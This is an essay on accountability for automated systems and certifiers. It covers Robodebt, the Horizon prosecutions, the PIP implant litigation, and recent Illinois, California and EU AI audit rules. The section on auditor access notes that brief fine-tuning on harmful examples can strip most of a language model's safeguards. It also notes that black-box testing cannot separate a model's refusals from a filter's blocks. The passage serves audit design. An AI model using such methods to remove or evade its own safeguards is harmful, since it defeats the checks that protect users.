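Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham (2019) use the term "agency laundering" for cases where someone responsible for an outcome hands a task to a technology or a procedure, which obscures their responsibility and keeps other people from demanding an explanation. Robodebt fits this description closely. Officials chose to treat an average as proof, but recipients got a letter that stated a sum and gave no sign that anyone had made a choice. In the Horizon case, the account explains the shortfalls better than it explains the trials. The Post Office could point to the software instead of explaining a figure, but it prosecuted openly and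 in its own name.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) distinguishes being able to understand a decision from being able to identify who is responsible for it. In the Horizon cases, everybody knew that the Post Office was responsible, because it was the prosecutor. But outsiders lacked the evidence to show that its reasons were bad, so it faced no consequences for twenty years.

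### Harm beyond the false debts

People who trust a system may disbelieve those who contradict it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the kind of person they are. Many subpostmasters testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having problems. Each knew about only one branch, while the Post Office could see the complaints from all of them. A single puzzled shopkeeper seemed much less reliable than a national computer system.

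Strictly, this fits Fricker's definition only if prejudice was involved, and a listener could have trusted the computer too much without being prejudiced. There is some evidence of prejudice. In a document that became public in 2023, the Post Office told investigators to classify suspects by offensive racial categories, though the document doesn't show that race decided whom they accused. In Australia, a minister warned on television that people with welfare debts could go to prison. The Royal Commission found that a minister had abused his power by using information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme, a finding he rejected.

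Robodebt also shows how officials can present a political choice as a technical one. Parliament should decide whether the state may assume that people earned the average and make them prove otherwise. The 2014 legal advice implied that Parliament would have to change the law first. Instead, the government introduced the scheme as an improvement in data matching. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people are more willing to accept even unfavourable decisions if they get reasons they can follow, and that a system's accuracy doesn't establish anyone's right to set its rules. On this view, Robodebt would have needed Parliament's approval even if the debts had been correct.

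Staff stopped checking in both cases. TRT World reports that Robodebt ran with little or no human oversight. The Court of Appeal found that, in many of the Horizon cases, Post Office investigators had not obtained the detailed transaction data that might have explained a shortfall. Neither case is good evidence of automation bias, although both resemble it, because there were other reasons not to check. The Australian government removed the checks to save money, and the Post Office's investigators worked for an organisation that wanted its money back. Staff who wanted to check may not have had the time or permission.

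After a scandal, people may distrust systems that deserve more trust. Baroness Kidron fears that the presumption will create distrust in the law, now that AI can produce convincing falsehoods. There is little direct evidence that distrust spreads in this way, but Horizon provides an example. Mr Justice Fraser thought the version now in use was much more robust than its predecessors, yet in 2024 Fujitsu told the Post Office that it would not support any action against subpostmasters over shortfalls. If somebody stole from a branch today, prosecutors might struggle to prove it from Horizon's accounts, even though those accounts are probably right.

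### What software caused and what people caused

Horizon's faults started the harm, and the way people responded to them made it so large and so long. If the Post Office had been candid about the faults, subpostmasters would still have seen false shortfalls, but the helpline would have told them about known errors and engineers would have corrected the accounts. Most people would have lost some sleep and perhaps some money. If the software had been perfect but the Post Office just as unwilling to listen, clerks would still have made typing mistakes. The Post Office would have pursued some of them as thieves, but there would have been far fewer shortfalls to pursue.

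In July 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office warned that the Fujitsu engineer who had given evidence for it had known of faults and not mentioned them. (The engineer told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him.) The Post Office didn't tell the people it had convicted, and no court quashed a subpostmaster's conviction until December 2020, a seven-year delay that no software fault can account for.

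Most of the prosecutions came before 2013, however, and for those it matters whether officials knew about the faults or only should have known. The inquiry's phrase, "knew or should have known", covers both. Officials who knew the computer could be wrong and relied on it anyway were exploiting its unearned credibility with juries, whereas those who sincerely believed it and never looked for errors were victims of that credibility themselves, with terrible results for other people.

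The distinction also matters for reform. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports the ministry's caution that new evidence rules would not deal with deliberate failures to disclose. Misra's trial supports the ministry, because the jury heard a witness for Horizon and still convicted her. Abolishing the presumption would mainly protect defendants from prosecutors who have never asked whether their system works. Green insists that explaining how harsh the law was should not lessen the culpability of the Post Office's managers and lawyers or of those at Fujitsu.

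The Robodebt program did its division correctly. The blame lies with the people who decided what to divide, ignored the advice that this was unlawful, and kept the tribunal's rulings from changing the scheme.

Few of the people responsible for Horizon have had to answer for it personally. In June 2026 the English solicitors' regulator referred the Post Office's former general counsel to a disciplinary tribunal for failing to give oral evidence to the inquiry. The referral concerns her conduct after the main events. The regulator's wider investigations and a police inquiry continue. Rose reports in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* (2026) that in October the board that advises the government on Horizon compensation was concerned that legal regulators might not have strong enough powers to investigate the lawyers involved.

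## Making operators and certifiers answerable

Subpostmasters and Australian benefit recipients couldn't see the records behind the figures they disputed, and for years they couldn't make the organisations that held those records face consequences for being wrong. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies to AI the idea of a forum that can question an actor and impose consequences. Kun's example is Magna Carta, which in 1215 let any four of 25 elected barons confront the king with a grievance, backed by the threat of armed force. He also requires the system to change afterwards, a step that other accounts often omit. The Australian tribunal members who rejected averaged debts had the information and heard the arguments, but the scheme continued.

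Lawmakers and regulators have six main ways to attach consequences to a verdict or certificate:

| Device | Who must do what | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent appointment | A regulator or central fund picks and pays the certifier | Certifiers who fear losing the client | Somebody has to run and finance the scheme |
| Access | The party examined opens its records and systems | Tests too shallow to find the fault | Expert time and the risk of leaks |
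| Publication | The certifier or regulator publishes refusals as well as passes | Owners who try until something passes | Lasting damage to owners who have fixed the fault |
| Expiry and revocation | The certifier re-examines, and withdraws the certificate if necessary | Certificates that no longer match the product | Repeated inspections |
| Reasons and appeal | The operator explains, and an independent body can reverse the decision | Errors about individuals | Staff time and delay |
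| Liability | The certifier compensates people it harmed by carelessness | Certifiers who lose little from a false pass | Insurance, excessive caution, fewer certifiers |

### Appointment, publication and expiry

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for independent appointment, although it also changed auditors' pay and added back-checks. Most laws set a weaker rule, which lets the examined party choose the certifier but bans fees that depend on the result. This prevents a client from buying a pass outright, but a disappointed client can still hire a different certifier the next year.

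Publishing refusals would help readers spot owners who shop around for a certifier, because a certificate granted on the third attempt otherwise looks the same as one granted on the first.

Researchers disagree about whether publishing restaurant inspection results reduces illness. Los Angeles County began to make restaurants display their hygiene grades in 1998. The economists Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data in 2019 and found no such benefit. They attributed the apparent fall to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions beforehand. The higher scores don't prove that hygiene improved either, because inspectors may become more lenient when a bad grade can ruin a business. When certifiers' decisions are published, a refusal does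 the owner more harm, so the owner has more reason to pressure the certifier. Publication therefore works better if someone other than the owner appoints the certifier.

Expiry dates on certificates protect readers only if the new inspection could find something the old one missed. Brazilian dam owners needed a new declaration twice a year, and this did not save the people below the dam at Brumadinho. Revoking a certificate can be faster than waiting for it to expire, but somebody has to notice the problem and be willing to act on it.

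### Reasons and appeals

EU law gives people some right to an explanation when a computer makes an important decision about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check rated their credit as too poor. The EU Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had actually used their data. The company might be able to provide this by explaining how different data would have changed the result, but not by just handing over a mathematical formula. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show them to a court or data protection authority, which then decides what the customer may see.

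An explanation of this kind would have quickly exposed the flaw in Robodebt. A letter that read "if we had used your fortnightly payslips instead of your annual income, you would owe nothing" would have shown recipients what to dispute and officials what was wrong with the method.

But appeals usually correct only one decision at a time. An agency can refund the few people who appeal and keep charging everyone else, unless a ruling on the method it used for all of them binds it in similar cases or is at least made public. Appeals also cost money and cause delay, even when the original decision was right. British ministers gave delay as their reason for not reforming the presumption that computers work.

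### The PIP breast implants

The longest test of a certifier's liability to the public concerned breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures, and the French regulator stopped sales in March 2010. By then, an estimated 300,000 or more women worldwide had PIP implants. The company went into liquidation and a court later convicted its founder of fraud, so women seeking compensation turned to the certifier.

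PIP had chosen TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV SÜD, as its notified body. This is the EU's term for an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Under the EU's Medical Devices Directive, TÜV Rheinland had to assess the implant's design documents, approve PIP's quality system and inspect that system periodically. The directive allowed it to visit unannounced and to test products where necessary, but did not require either routinely. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and PIP's staff hid the evidence of industrial silicone beforehand. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had implants tested.

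Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, it must take all steps necessary to do its job. The Court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, and that national law determines when a careless one must compensate them.

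National courts then reached different results:

- *Germany.* The Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim in June 2017, because she had not shown that TÜV Rheinland had any such warning. In 2020 it ruled on a health insurer's claim for the cost of removing implants. It accepted that a notified body can be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court to examine whether TÜV Rheinland had broken its duties.
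- *France.* In January 2017 a court in Toulon ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay about 20,000 women €3,000 each, roughly €60 million. In an earlier set of claims, an appeal court had cleared the company in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that decision in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in 2021. Further litigation followed.

Under the EU Court's rule, a certifier must investigate thoroughly only after it sees signs of trouble, which gives it a legal reason not to look for them. Comparing PIP's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold might have exposed the fraud, but the certifier had no general duty to make that comparison. Making negligent certifiers pay therefore achieves little if they are required to do little, because a certifier that does everything required is hard to call negligent. The EU later changed the duty in its 2017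 Medical Device Regulation, which requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years.

### The case against wide liability

Courts have often protected certifiers from claims by people who had not hired them. In *Ultramares v Touche* (1931), accountants had certified the balance sheet of an insolvent company, and a lender relied on it. The New York judge Benjamin Cardozo refused to make the accountants pay for mere negligence because he feared that such claims could expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

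The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided a similar case about a cracked ship, the *Nicholas H*, in 1995. A surveyor from a classification society, which certifies that ships are fit to sail, called for permanent repairs but let the ship continue with temporary ones after its owners objected. The ship sank about a week later. The cargo's owners sued the society, but most of the judges held that it owed them no duty. They reasoned that a society with such a duty would need more insurance and might refuse to survey the ships that most needed it.

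Simple arithmetic supports part of this worry. Suppose a certifier charges €20,000, which just covers its costs, and each certificate carries a 0.1% chance of a €50 million claim. Its expected liability is €50,000 per certificate, so it must charge at least €70,000 or turn the client away. It could also protect itself by rejecting safe products or by adding so many qualifications that the certificate is uninformative. Small firms might leave the market, and a regulator would then find it hard to ban any of the few certifiers left.

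A shortage of certifiers can do harm. After the EU tightened its rules on medical devices, fewer certifiers (called notified bodies) qualified, and manufacturers waited longer for assessments. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines to 2027 and 2028 because hospitals might have run out of some devices. But stricter requirements for certifiers caused most of the certifier shortage, so this case is only indirect evidence about liability.

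But if the certifier is immune, patients, couriers and people who live below dams pay the €50,000 instead, and they can do less to prevent the harm. A reasonable compromise would make certifiers liable for negligence but not for every undetected fraud, cap their total liability, and require insurance up to the cap. Claims would then be predictable enough to insure, and a certifier would still lose more by passing something carelessly than it earned in fees. The cap would leave some victims of a large disaster without full compensation, so the manufacturer would need insurance too.

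### Illinois and California

Illinois was the first American state to require outside audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking.

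The auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follows it. The developer writes the framework, so it can pass by setting undemanding rules and keeping to them. A risk is catastrophic, roughly, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A pharmacy chatbot that gives one customer after another a wrong dose would normally be outside the scope.

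Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and DLA Piper notes that no provision gives them an explicit right to the full report. From 2029 the state will publish anonymous, aggregated information about serious incidents each year, so readers won't learn which auditor had passed the developer involved.

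Under the Illinois law, a developer that skips the audit, breaks its own framework or makes misleading statements about it can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The law sets no fine for an auditor that wrongly reports compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for these fines, although a state agency can impose smaller penalties itself, such as $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement. The law gives injured people no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights intact. Its protection for whistleblowers may matter more than the fines, because employees are most likely to know that an auditor was misled.

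California took a different route in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require developers to hire one, though the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, presents it as a landmark in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A company that wants an assessment can pay market rates for it, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the outcome.

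By 2028 a state agency must write criteria for designating organisations and procedures for suspending or ending a designation, taking account of conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports. Each designated organisation must report yearly on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding, but need not report how many companies it passed or failed.

An early version of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if its model held a certificate from a recognised body when the injury happened. The injured person would have had to rebut that presumption, probably with records that the developer held. Under the final law, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so a judge can ask what the auditor tested.

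The companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of controls needed to comply with California law without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not assess their own work or negotiate for a job with the client during the audit. Earlier drafts also banned them from taking such a job for a year afterwards. The report must list what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in access, which would help readers avoid assuming too much. But the auditor must give the report only to the company examined, and the law does not require the company to publish it. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register after giving them a chance to respond.

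The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the auditor registration scheme. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted a software industry group's concern that audits are costly and the field is still developing. A hearing summary by Citizen Portal reports a stronger objection from the California Chamber of Commerce, that a register without clear standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust". The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its objection is reasonable because registration identifies an auditor without showing that it is competent.

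Other American governments may follow. DLA Piper describes a draft bill that would have the federal government license and oversee auditors of large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

### The EU AI Act

European law has larger fines but requires fewer outside assessments than its reputation suggests. For most of the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, including hiring and decisions about public benefits, the provider assesses its own system. Some biometric systems need a notified body, as do AI systems in products such as medical devices that already required one. The provider normally chooses and pays it. (A program like Robodebt's, which divided by 26 under rules that officials wrote, would probably not count as AI at all.)

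When a notified body is involved, the Act addresses several problems with earlier certificates. An applicant must declare that it has not applied to another notified body for the same assessment, and notified bodies must tell each other about refusals and withdrawals, which makes it harder to try one certifier after another. Certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. The notified body can demand training data and, if other ways of checking have failed, access to the trained model.

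Notified bodies and providers that neglect their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and can demand access to the models, including their source code. This is the closest any of these laws comes to independent appointment, although the Commission decides when to use the power.

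The EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A separate EU directive on defective products applies from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This presumption would help people in the subpostmasters' position overcome the problem of missing records, but the directive covers harms such as injury and damaged property, not a false debt. It is also aimed at manufacturers and sellers, so it doesn't make certifiers liable.

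### Voluntary promises

In Washington, the main commitments are voluntary. On 9 September 2026, the advocacy group ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish a voluntary framework for government review of advanced models that supported an executive order of 2 June. The letter objected to a confidential process. Outsiders can't judge how much to trust a favourable review unless they know what the reviewers look for.

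On 29 September Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a separate accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes provisions for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is not legally enforceable. According to Gizmodo, Trump named Jay Clayton on 4 October to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Without legal powers, the force would depend on the companies' cooperation.

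Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Embedded evaluators could see problems that a visitor with a week's access would miss. But they could also come to share the staff's outlook, and the developer that invited them can ask them to leave. The promise would be stronger if someone outside the company chose the evaluators and if the evaluators could publish warnings without the company's permission.

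The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the auditor | What becomes public | What follows a failure or false pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | A summary and a redacted report | Fines for the developer, none named for the auditor |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an audit | The criteria for designation | The auditor can lose its designation |
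| California AB 1405 | The company | A register of auditors | The auditor can be removed and referred to the attorney general |
| EU AI Act | Usually the provider, if it needs an outside body | A database entry for many high-risk systems | Fines for providers and notified bodies; withdrawal of the certificate |
| White House accord | Presumably the company | Whatever the company chooses | No legal penalty |
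| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the developer | Whatever the two sides agree | Damage to reputation |

### What an auditor needs to see

An auditor free to investigate as it chooses can still miss a great deal if it can only question a model and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this black-box access. The paper contrasts it with white-box access, where the auditor can examine and modify the model's internal workings, and with "outside-the-box" access to the training data, documents and the developer's own test results.

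Suppose a black-box auditor asks the pharmacy's chatbot for lethal doses 1,000 times and gets 1,000 refusals. The auditor can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the requests, so it doesn't know what would happen without the filter. The auditor also guessed which 1,000 questions to ask out of a practically endless number.

A white-box auditor can test the model and the filter separately. It can calculate which changes of wording push the model hardest towards a dangerous answer, instead of guessing. It can also train the model briefly on a few harmful examples to find out whether the dangerous knowledge is still there. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which such training removed nearly all of a language model's safeguards. The auditor might also learn from internal documents that the developer's staff had found a weakness in questions about children's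 medicines, and so know where to look.

Developers fear that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can run tests through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model, or work in a secure room under legal duties of confidentiality, as auditors in other industries do. Three of these researchers worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for developers and would benefit from wider access. Access also doesn't guarantee understanding, since nobody can yet read a model's intentions from its internal numbers. The paper makes a more modest recommendation that would take almost no effort to follow, which is that every audit report should state what access the auditor had. A report of no dangerous behaviour is much weaker evidence if the auditor could only ask the model questions.

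### A board to write the standards

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but there are few such standards for advanced AI. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) argues that writing one fixed standard would be a mistake, and that having several competing standards does harm because developers can ignore them or pick the most convenient. It proposes a permanent board that keeps revising the standards, as accounting boards do with the standards for company accounts.

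Their main argument is that AI changes too quickly for an audit standard from the previous year to cover new developments. In under a year, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's underlying model and added the ability to interpret and create images. Outsiders also built AutoGPT, which chains a language model's answers together to carry out long plans, a use that OpenAI had not tested for. A model can even become more dangerous without changing, if someone releases a biological design tool that it can operate.

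Manheim and colleagues want the board to make auditors examine how a company collects data and how it trains and monitors its models, since a finished model may show no trace of a fault in its training data. They also want auditors to assess safety culture, such as whether junior staff can stop a release. People whom AI systems have harmed should help decide what auditors look for.

A board does not guarantee demanding standards. The DNA software standard came from such a body, which invited public comments but still asked laboratories only to "consider" the most important source of error. Manheim and colleagues acknowledge that industries can capture the bodies that regulate them. A board would need members who don't sell or buy audits, and the power to write "shall measure" where companies would prefer "should consider". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee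 analysed a version of SB 813 that included a similar body, a state standards and safety commission, but the final law relies on an existing agency and working groups.

### When a weak audit is better than none

Supporters of these laws can reply that an imperfect audit is better than none, which is true if nobody would otherwise check. Suppose buyers would buy all of 1,000 systems without checking them, and 200 are unsafe. A lax audit that passes 80% of the unsafe systems would still keep the other 40 off the market.

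Now suppose every buyer already runs its own inspection, which passes only 20% of unsafe systems. Without the audit, buyers accept 40 unsafe systems. If they keep inspecting after the audit arrives, and the two checks make independent mistakes, the number falls to 32. If they all rely on the audit instead, it rises to 160. Let *a* be the share of unsafe systems that pass the audit, *b* the share that pass the buyer's inspection, and *d* the share of buyers who stop inspecting because of the certificate. The audit reduces the number of unsafe systems in use only if

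d < b(1 − a) / [a(1 − b)]

With these figures, the lax audit does more harm than good if more than 6.25% of buyers drop their own inspection. An audit as strict as the buyers' inspection would never make things worse, even if every buyer relied on it. The calculation leaves out the cost of inspections, and a buyer who saves a large sum by skipping one might reasonably accept a little more risk.

Regulators and courts can also rely on an audit or certificate instead of checking for themselves. A regulator might cancel its own tests because a company has an auditor's report, and a court that presumed a company had taken reasonable care because it held a certificate would look less closely at the evidence. A weak audit is therefore most useful when it states its limits, creates records that a later investigator can use, and doesn't limit anyone else's right to check.

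Illinois's law partly meets these conditions. It is the only state law that requires an outside review of the largest developers' risk controls, and it makes developers keep the full report for as long as a model is deployed and for five years afterwards. But those developers already voluntarily let some outside specialists test their models. If a developer stops this testing in 2028 because it now has an official auditor, customers could get an additional report but less evidence about the model itself.
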